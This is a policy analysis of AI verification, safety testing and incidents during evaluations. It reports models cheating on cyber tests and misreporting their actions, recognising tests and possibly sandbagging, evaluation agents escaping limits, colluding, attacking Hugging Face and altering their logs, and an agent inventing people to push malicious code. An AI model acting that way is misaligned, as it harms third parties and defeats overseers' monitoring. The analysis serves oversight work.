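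These bodies give smaller countries a voice and a common set of facts, much as the *International AI Safety Report* does, but they have no right to test a model or demand a company's records. They also lack the support of the United States, which has the most capable developers. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

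### How one state could check another

A government that joins a serious agreement has to show that it is keeping its promises, without handing over its companies' models. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ in how much secrecy each side would have to give up.

Shared tests would be the least demanding form of agreement. The two governments would agree on a set of tasks, run them on their own models and exchange the scores. Each side could check the other's scores for open-weight models by repeating the tests, but would have to take the scores for closed models on trust. Developers could also train their models on the tasks, which may be why Chinese models did so much worse on CAISI's private programming test than on a public one. Neither government would want to share its most realistic tests for biological weapons, because the other side could learn something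 from them.

Hosted testing would let a foreign tester examine a closed model without seeing its weights (the parameters). It could work like this:

1. The developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and gives it to the tester.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model onto a sealed computer, and the tester loads encrypted tasks.
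3. The computer confirms the fingerprint, runs the tasks and releases only the scores and whatever transcripts both sides have agreed to share.

The result would prove that a particular model got a particular score. If the tester could later check the fingerprint of the model in use, it could also tell whether the developer had swapped or updated the model. But the developer might have a stronger model that it never submitted, and the submitted one might perform badly on purpose. Both sides would also have to trust the sealed computer. China might suspect a backdoor in an American chip, and the United States might suspect one in a Chinese chip.

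Accounting for computing power tackles the problem of models that nobody declares. Training a large model takes many chips for a long time, and the number needed is

N = C / (F × u × t)

where C is the total number of operations, F is the number a chip can perform each second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the training time in seconds. With C at 10²⁶, F at 10¹⁵, u at 40% and a 90-day run, N is about 32,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they might draw 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing a new site of that size. If each government declared its chips and what they were doing, the other could compare the declaration with sales records, satellite images and electricity use.

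Such accounts could show that a country had enough chips for a large undeclared run, or that its known chips were too busy for one. They would be little help in judging what a model could do. They would also miss smuggled chips, runs spread over many small sites, and training methods that need fewer operations. A busy data centre may be serving customers rather than training a model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, suggested a way to tell the difference. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights, and an inspector could repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training to check whether it led from one snapshot to the next.

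Inspectors could visit data centres to check the declarations. They would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips at a site is doing forbidden work, the chance that a random sample of s chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If 1% of the chips are doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise the work and that nobody moves it before they arrive. Sampling can't find anything at a site that the government has hidden. Companies would also fear, with some justification, that foreign inspectors were spies.

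Incident notices are the only one of these measures that the United States and China have agreed to in principle. A notice can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the absence of a notice doesn't show that no accident has happened. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later. An AI accident releases no radiation for other countries to detect, and a victim that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether a person or a runaway AI agent is responsible.

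No combination of these measures would catch every violation, but an agreement could work as long as it caught cheating before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. If one side had an eight-month lead and inspectors could usually detect a secret project within three months, the leader could respond in time. Relying on a lead makes the agreement less attractive to the country that is behind, which might see equal limits on both sides as a way to keep it there. China would probably want something in return, such as easier access to advanced chips. The United States, however, was tightening its chip restrictions the same week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

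According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even those. Such exchanges could include agreeing on what counts as an incident and testing the same open-weight models. Hosted testing will need more engineering before either government relies on it for its security.

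### An international agency

The two governments could run these checks by inspecting each other, but other countries with large data centres would then be outside the agreement. Several researchers have therefore proposed an international agency, though they disagree about how much power it should have.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an agency certify governments instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check that the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members could refuse to trade in AI products with countries that didn't meet it. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators, and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from countries whose oversight it finds inadequate.

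*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a stronger penalty. A country without a certified system of regulation would be unable to import advanced chips. This would work well against countries that depend on imports, but less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, and hardly at all against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

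The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, went much further in November 2025. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and allow monitoring. An agency could enforce simple limits like these more easily than it could judge whether a model was safe. But the treaty would stop the work that the leading companies depend on, and no major government supports it.

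Many of these proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes aren't diverting material to weapons. The comparison has some merit because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and come from a few suppliers, and the largest facilities are difficult to hide.

The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker on what inspectors would measure. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and can weigh what a country has, but inspectors have no equivalent way to measure a model's ability to make a pathogen. A model is also easier to move than plutonium, and it can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive, and a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. An AI agency would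 therefore have to detect a dangerous model before or during training, because afterwards there might be copies in many places.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept only those they volunteer for. An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would closely inspect countries with no frontier developers and exempt the United States and China, which have most of them.

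The IAEA missed violations even where it had full inspection rights. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. Members then agreed to wider powers, including visits to places a country had not declared, though each country could choose whether to accept them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

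The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model. The United States and China both belong to it, and both let international inspectors into commercial chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. Chemicals, like chips, have many ordinary uses, and private companies own most of the plants. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but as of 2025 none had done so, perhaps because each feared the same demand in return.

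The convention took more than a decade to negotiate and entered into force in 1997. If an AI agency took as long to set up, developers would release many more generations of models first, so its supporters need something that works sooner. The September channel could be a start if officials agree on who answers it and what they must report. A government willing to admit an accident might later accept shared tests and eventually inspections.

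## Do the tests measure the risks?

A company's safety team, a government institute and a foreign inspector would all collect the same kind of evidence about a model, a record of what it did on a set of tasks. That record is useful only if it reflects the danger the model poses in the world. Testers infer an ability from a score, and governments infer a risk of harm from the ability. If the tests find nothing alarming, people may also infer that the model is safe. These inferences go wrong for different reasons, and the last is by far the weakest.

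### From a score to an ability

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own way in.

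AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, gives results for three OpenAI models. The models worked without human help or internet access, and AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
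| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence of an ability even though the sample is small. If a model succeeds with probability p in each run, it succeeds in all twelve with probability p¹². That is below 5% when p is less than 0.78, so the model's true success rate on this network is very probably above 75%.

It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond this network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. A set-up mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they in effect started with a foothold. In the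 next version, AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately from attacks that start from a foothold.

The missing security team is an old problem. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of the puzzle-style tests that AISI's ranges were meant to improve on. The omission matters because models may be worse at hiding than at breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, which usually means avoiding detection, the scores were 52% and 51%. Zero Energy did not test evasion, the skill that had barely improved.

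Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", although the same model beat AISI's hardened range every time. Both results can be right, because testers have no common standard for how well defended a hardened target must be. A government that read only one result could misjudge what the model can do.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have done so with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts. AISI's engineers also raised a model's cyber score by improving its scaffold without changing the model, so the lower score had partly reflected the testers' effort.

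The risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, it would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed cares more about these chances than about the 10% average a tester might report, and could afford many attempts at a few hundred dollars each.

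Scores can also be too high if models cheat. In AISI's cheating study of July 2026, all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules of its cyber tests. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives a rate of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

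Cheating on that scale can badly distort a score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and gets the right answer on another 14 by cheating. A tester who counts correct answers without checking for cheating would report 54% instead of 40%. AISI believes its transcript checks have kept undetected cheating out of its published results. But its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

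Asking a model afterwards what it did can't replace reading the record, because the models did not reliably report their actions. In fewer than half of cases, they said that what they had done was wrong. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence, because it often didn't mention the cheating. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, but it expects them to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Checking a score could therefore take longer even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

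Old test questions also inflate scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a technology company's blog. The newer flaws may be harder, or some of the older ones may have been in the model's training data. The lower score is probably the better guide for a government worried about flaws that nobody has patched yet.

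Testers can check their simulations against real systems. Over two weeks, the AI Security Institute used several frontier models to look for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform, where engineers test changes before they go live. The models helped its staff find and fix several real problems. This shows that models can help find faults in real systems as well as simulated ones, though finding a fault with the owner's cooperation is easier than exploiting it when the owner is hostile.

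### From an ability to harm

A model's dangerous ability causes harm only if someone uses it or the model acts on its own. An attacker has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards and carry out the attack. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards than the version AISI tested, and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users. Zero Energy therefore measured what the model could do for someone who had overcome the tighter safeguards, or for someone inside OpenAI to whom they never applied.

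British officials waited some time for the growth in AI's hacking skills to show up in attacks. By September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen one in early November, when the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months.

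Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Their attacks were nothing like what the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The NCSC thought the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

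So far, the reported harm has depended more on the price and availability of models than on the skill of the best one. A weaker model that lets criminals try thousands of badly maintained networks could do more damage this year than a stronger one that few people can use. A government that tests only the most advanced models could miss this, so it also needs to know what cheap models can do and how much a successful attack costs. The fall in Zero Energy's median cost from $429 to $168 between two models may matter as much as the perfect scores.

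Biology test scores leave out the physical work needed to cause harm, which a model can describe but a person has to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether models help novices with that work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the ordinary internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous questions.

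Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

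| Outcome | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result, but they may have helped people grow cells. If the models gave no help with that task, a gap as large as the one between the full groups would arise by chance about 6% of the time. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work after the first task into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step.

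Participants' conversations with the models suggest why this progress did not lead to more finished viruses. People got usable instructions for growing cells but struggled with assembling DNA, for which the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is a useful check on written tests. For the models and novices they studied, a biology score would have overstated the practical danger. Models had greatly helped the novices in AISI's uplift study write protocols, but a novice with a feasible protocol is evidently still far from completing the experiment.

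The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. So few people finished that the estimate is very imprecise. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the rate by about three-quarters, or could have more than doubled it. A trial of this size would miss a true doubling more than half the time. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the interval still included no effect.

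Modest improvements at each stage of a long procedure can also greatly increase the share of people who finish it. As a rough illustration, if people have a 40% chance of success at each of three independent stages, 6.4% of them complete all three, which is close to the rate in the trial. If a better model raised the chance at each stage to 60%, 21.6% would finish. A model that stopped giving people the wrong DNA sequences might remove one of the main obstacles.

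The participants also represented only one kind of possible attacker. Someone with laboratory training, or with more time and a few colleagues, might have less trouble with the manual work and benefit more from a model's advice. But the trial left out some of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining restricted materials or spreading a pathogen. By December 2026 the models in the trial were well over a year old, and a trial with current models would be the best way to find out whether the results still hold.

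### From a clean result to safety

Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000. If testers run it n times, the chance that they see at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a model has a fault that appears in an average of one in 1,000 runs, testers who do 100 runs have about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. More than nine times out of ten, they would get a clean result from a faulty model.

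To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, they need enough clean runs that a model with a rate of 0.1% would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 runs. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run in Zero Energy, testing one model on one scenario would cost roughly $500,000.

Even then, the result might not be reassuring. A model that carries out a million tasks a day with a failure rate of 0.1% would fail 1,000 times a day. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

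The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, that the tests resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. None of these assumptions holds well in practice.

Failures tend to cluster around particular situations. Suppose one kind of request in 1,000 always causes the dangerous behaviour and the others never do. If testers try 100 kinds of request 30 times each, they have 3,000 runs but only about a 10% chance of finding the fault. Repeating the same tests makes the result look more certain without testing any new kinds of request.

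Attackers search for a request that gets past a model's safeguards, and once somebody finds one, others can copy it. A failure that is extremely rare among ordinary users could then happen every time for people who mean harm. This is why AISI measures how long an expert takes to break the safeguards instead of relying on a random sample of requests.

Testers also miss some failures. If their monitor detects only half of them, they need about 6,000 runs with no detected failures, instead of 3,000, to reach the same confidence. They may not know what share of failures the monitor misses, because they can check it only against failures they found another way.

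A further problem is that models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two AISI co-authors, gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked them to judge which came from tests. There were 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. The study measured recognition with a score called AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition 1.

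The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's closed family scored highest. Scores also depended on the questions used. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered measured recognition by up to 0.08, and questions that worked well for one model could produce scores close to chance for another.

Models that recognise a test don't necessarily behave differently in it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Outside testers can use that method only if the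 developer lets them work on the model's internals. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters most when testers want to know how it will behave, because a model that follows its instructions in an obvious test might not follow them elsewhere. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because nothing it does there has real consequences, which could make it look more dangerous than it is. Recognition matters less in tests of ability, since a model that breaks into Zero Energy has the skill even if it knows the network is fake. But a model could  fail such a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

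### What imperfect tests can still show

Supporters of testing can accept all this and still argue that tests are worth running, because a test can reveal that a model is dangerous even if it can't prove that the model is safe. One well-documented success is enough to show that a model has an ability, even if it has failed many other tests.

Evidence from the Astra models supports this argument. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said that its early evaluations could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI later concluded that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called for a response on the day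 AISI published. Zero Energy had a set-up error and no defenders, but it still gave the government a warning it could act on.

AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair way to interpret a success, as long as someone has ruled out cheating and described the test conditions accurately. The objections about rare failures, weak elicitation and sandbagging concern dangers that tests miss, so they don't weaken the evidence for a danger that a test has found.

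The argument is weaker for risks that nobody thought to test. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI could observe this because the range allowed unexpected methods, whereas a test with one correct answer per question would have shown only a higher score.

It doesn't work at all where a clean result lets a model go ahead or avoid further review, as can happen under the Seoul commitments and the NSA's secret threshold. Both rely on tests to show that something is absent, which is what tests do worst. A cautious government could allow for this weakness by setting the threshold well below the point of danger.

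A test that finds no dangerous ability is most convincing when the model fails badly at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, even with skilled testers trying hard to help it. In late 2023, models failed the great majority of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, so testers could conclude without 3,000 runs that the models couldn't break into a well-defended company on their own. Developers can no longer make that argument about the strongest models' cyber skills, and in biology Anthropic had stopped relying on it for Claude Opus 4 even before the laboratory trial began. Developers now have to argue that their safeguards will hold, and AISI's red-teaming gives good reason to doubt that.

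## Do the checks come early enough, and can they be run safely?

Governments timed most of their checks around a model's release. This made sense when models could do little by themselves, because release could expand a model's users from its developer's staff to millions of people, including some criminals. Executive Order 14409 still counts its 30-day period back from the date a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners.

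AISI now thinks serious risks already arise while companies are still developing and testing their models. An agent can attack someone before anyone has decided whether to release it, and several did so in the summer of 2026. An unreleased model can also speed up work on its successor, leaving testers less time to keep up. The evidence for this second risk is less direct.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

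In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Some agents in the test got onto the internet, which was not allowed, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

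OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. Most of the dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
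| 8 to 13 July | The attack begins and reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 to 20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its agents were responsible |

KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face also told law enforcement. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. By 23 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

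The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

A check before release would not have covered the main attacker, which OpenAI (2026) described as an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release and has since deactivated. Training had probably contributed to the problem too. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which can teach them to do so again. A government tester who receives the finished model can detect this habit only after the model has learned it.

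OpenAI at first thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were trying to learn how the scoring software worked, so that their cheating would look legitimate. The agents had also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, which is a worse finding for anyone designing a check because monitoring depends on those logs.

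Soon afterwards, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Because this happened at three companies, carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

### AISI's own incident

On 28 July AISI discovered a similar problem in its own laboratory. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

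In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

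AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Before publishing its account in August, AISI told GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted others who were affected and found no evidence of real-world harm.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already studied how agents might escape a sealed test environment. In March it published a benchmark for this, and in April it reported that an agent inside one had identified AISI by name. But the July agents did not have to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

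Hard or impossible tasks seem to make this behaviour more likely. A mistake in some of AISI's instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%. But fixing the tasks would not be enough, because some of AISI's agents went beyond their limits even when they had what they needed.

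These incidents all happened under unusual conditions, with safeguards off and agents instructed to hack something. AISI doesn't know how likely the behaviour is under other conditions, or when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI's incident is also weaker evidence than OpenAI's that risk arises before release, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June. But it shows that a government can endanger the public by testing a model.

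### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to change three things before resuming them. It made the changes with support from the NCSC, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

- Staff must justify giving an agent internet access, and tighter controls limit what it can reach.
- Monitoring follows each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
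- Testers design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. They limit the possible damage in advance and check that the task has a solution.

On 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluations. The long pause had left Britain without its most demanding cyber tests for about two months.

Safer tests can also be less realistic. A human attacker can use the internet, so a model tested without it may fail at something it could do outside the test. This didn't matter for GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest range every time without internet access. But a slightly weaker model might have failed because it lacked a tool it could have found online, and AISI would have underestimated it.

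Better-behaved models would make testing safer, but AISI can't yet count on them. In October AISI published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were in a test, in which case their better behaviour would give AISI no reason to relax its controls. Not all of OpenAI's newer models improved. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models.

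Private testers face the same danger. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator testing how well models' behaviour matched what people intended. The agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data. A government that licenses outside assessors would therefore have to check whether they can contain a model as well as test it. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, could be a starting point.

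### AISI's letter and its October practices

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November about the second danger, that AI will speed up its own development. They said recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Their main conclusion, quoted in The Straits Times, is that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors "remain highly uncertain" about this.

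They were more definite about safety methods, writing that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The methods may still work, but a company planning to rely on them for a much stronger model can't yet show that they will.

The best outside estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". On those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress in that year without the help.

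Salvaggio has good reasons to be cautious. Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. But if the estimate is roughly right, as much progress now happens during a 30-day review as used to happen during a 60-day one. If the review period stays fixed, more will change before anyone outside the company can respond.

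In October the AI Security Institute set out advice on the technical practices and controls it thinks developers most urgently need. This came after Burnham pledged at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

Some of AISI's work already concerns what happens inside companies. In July it published early lessons from red-teaming the monitors that frontier companies use to detect misbehaviour by their own AI systems. If AISI can get a harmful action past a monitor, the company knows that the monitor might miss a real one. This kind of check suits internal deployment because a government can learn whether a company would notice a problem without taking a copy of its newest model.

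### One model, four months before release

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on 1 January, gives it to government testers on 1 April and releases it on 1 May. On 20 January, one of its agents breaks into another firm's network but injures nobody. The developer discovers the break-in on 27 January.

| Check | When it could first help | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
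| Tests on snapshots during training | Before 1 January | Early signs of a dangerous ability, though the finished model may be stronger |
| Tests of the company's monitors | From 1 January | Whether the company would notice an agent misbehaving |
| Incident report under the EU's code | By 1 February | The outline of the break-in, unless the research exemption applies |
| Incident report in California | By 11 February | Probably nothing, because the break-in injured nobody |
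| Quarterly summary of internal use | After 31 March | The company's own assessment of the risks |
| Pre-release access | From 1 April | What the nearly finished model can do and how well its safeguards work |
| Monitoring after release | From 1 May | How customers and criminals use it |

Government testers receive the model after three-quarters of its pre-release internal use has taken place. They may find that it can break into a company's network, but it already did so in January. They would learn about that attack only if the developer told them or gave them its logs.

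The company may also have moved on. If its development keeps pace with AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks, after four months its newest model could complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8

The public would get the January model in May, when staff might already be using one that could handle tasks 80% longer. This estimate is rough because AISI measured only the models it could test, and newer ones have exceeded the trend.

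Companies also use a model far more than a government can test it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack, whereas AISI's July evaluation had 122 runs. If an agent did something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a company with 20,000 agents could expect about 20 cases. AISI, with 122 runs, would have about an 11% chance of seeing even one. Rare failures are likely to appear first inside the company, so its internal records are valuable to a government.

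Release still matters more for some risks. Criminals can't normally use a model that stays inside a company unless someone steals it, and the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November involved models already available to outsiders. Checks just before release therefore make sense for crime and for help with weapons, but they come too late for loss of control or AI-driven research, which don't require outside users.

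### Watching models after release

Incident reporting is meant to help governments learn about dangers that tests missed. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that companies know far more than governments about AI's risks and may be reluctant to reveal serious failures. Evidence from real incidents can also settle disagreements that theory can't.

Existing reporting rules did not clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, a California emergency official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, according to Mission Local. LawAI found it "far from clear" whether the attack would trigger the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen its law.

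A shorter deadline alone would have achieved little, because OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. A 72-hour rule would have given it until 23 July, and a 15-day rule until 4 August.

Requiring reports of near misses could have made more difference. If the alert on 27 June had required a report within 72 hours, officials would have heard by 30 June, more than a week before the attack. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the attack was near its peak. The on-call staff had judged that the evaluation could continue, so the rule would have needed to cover any unauthorised internet access, however harmless it seemed.

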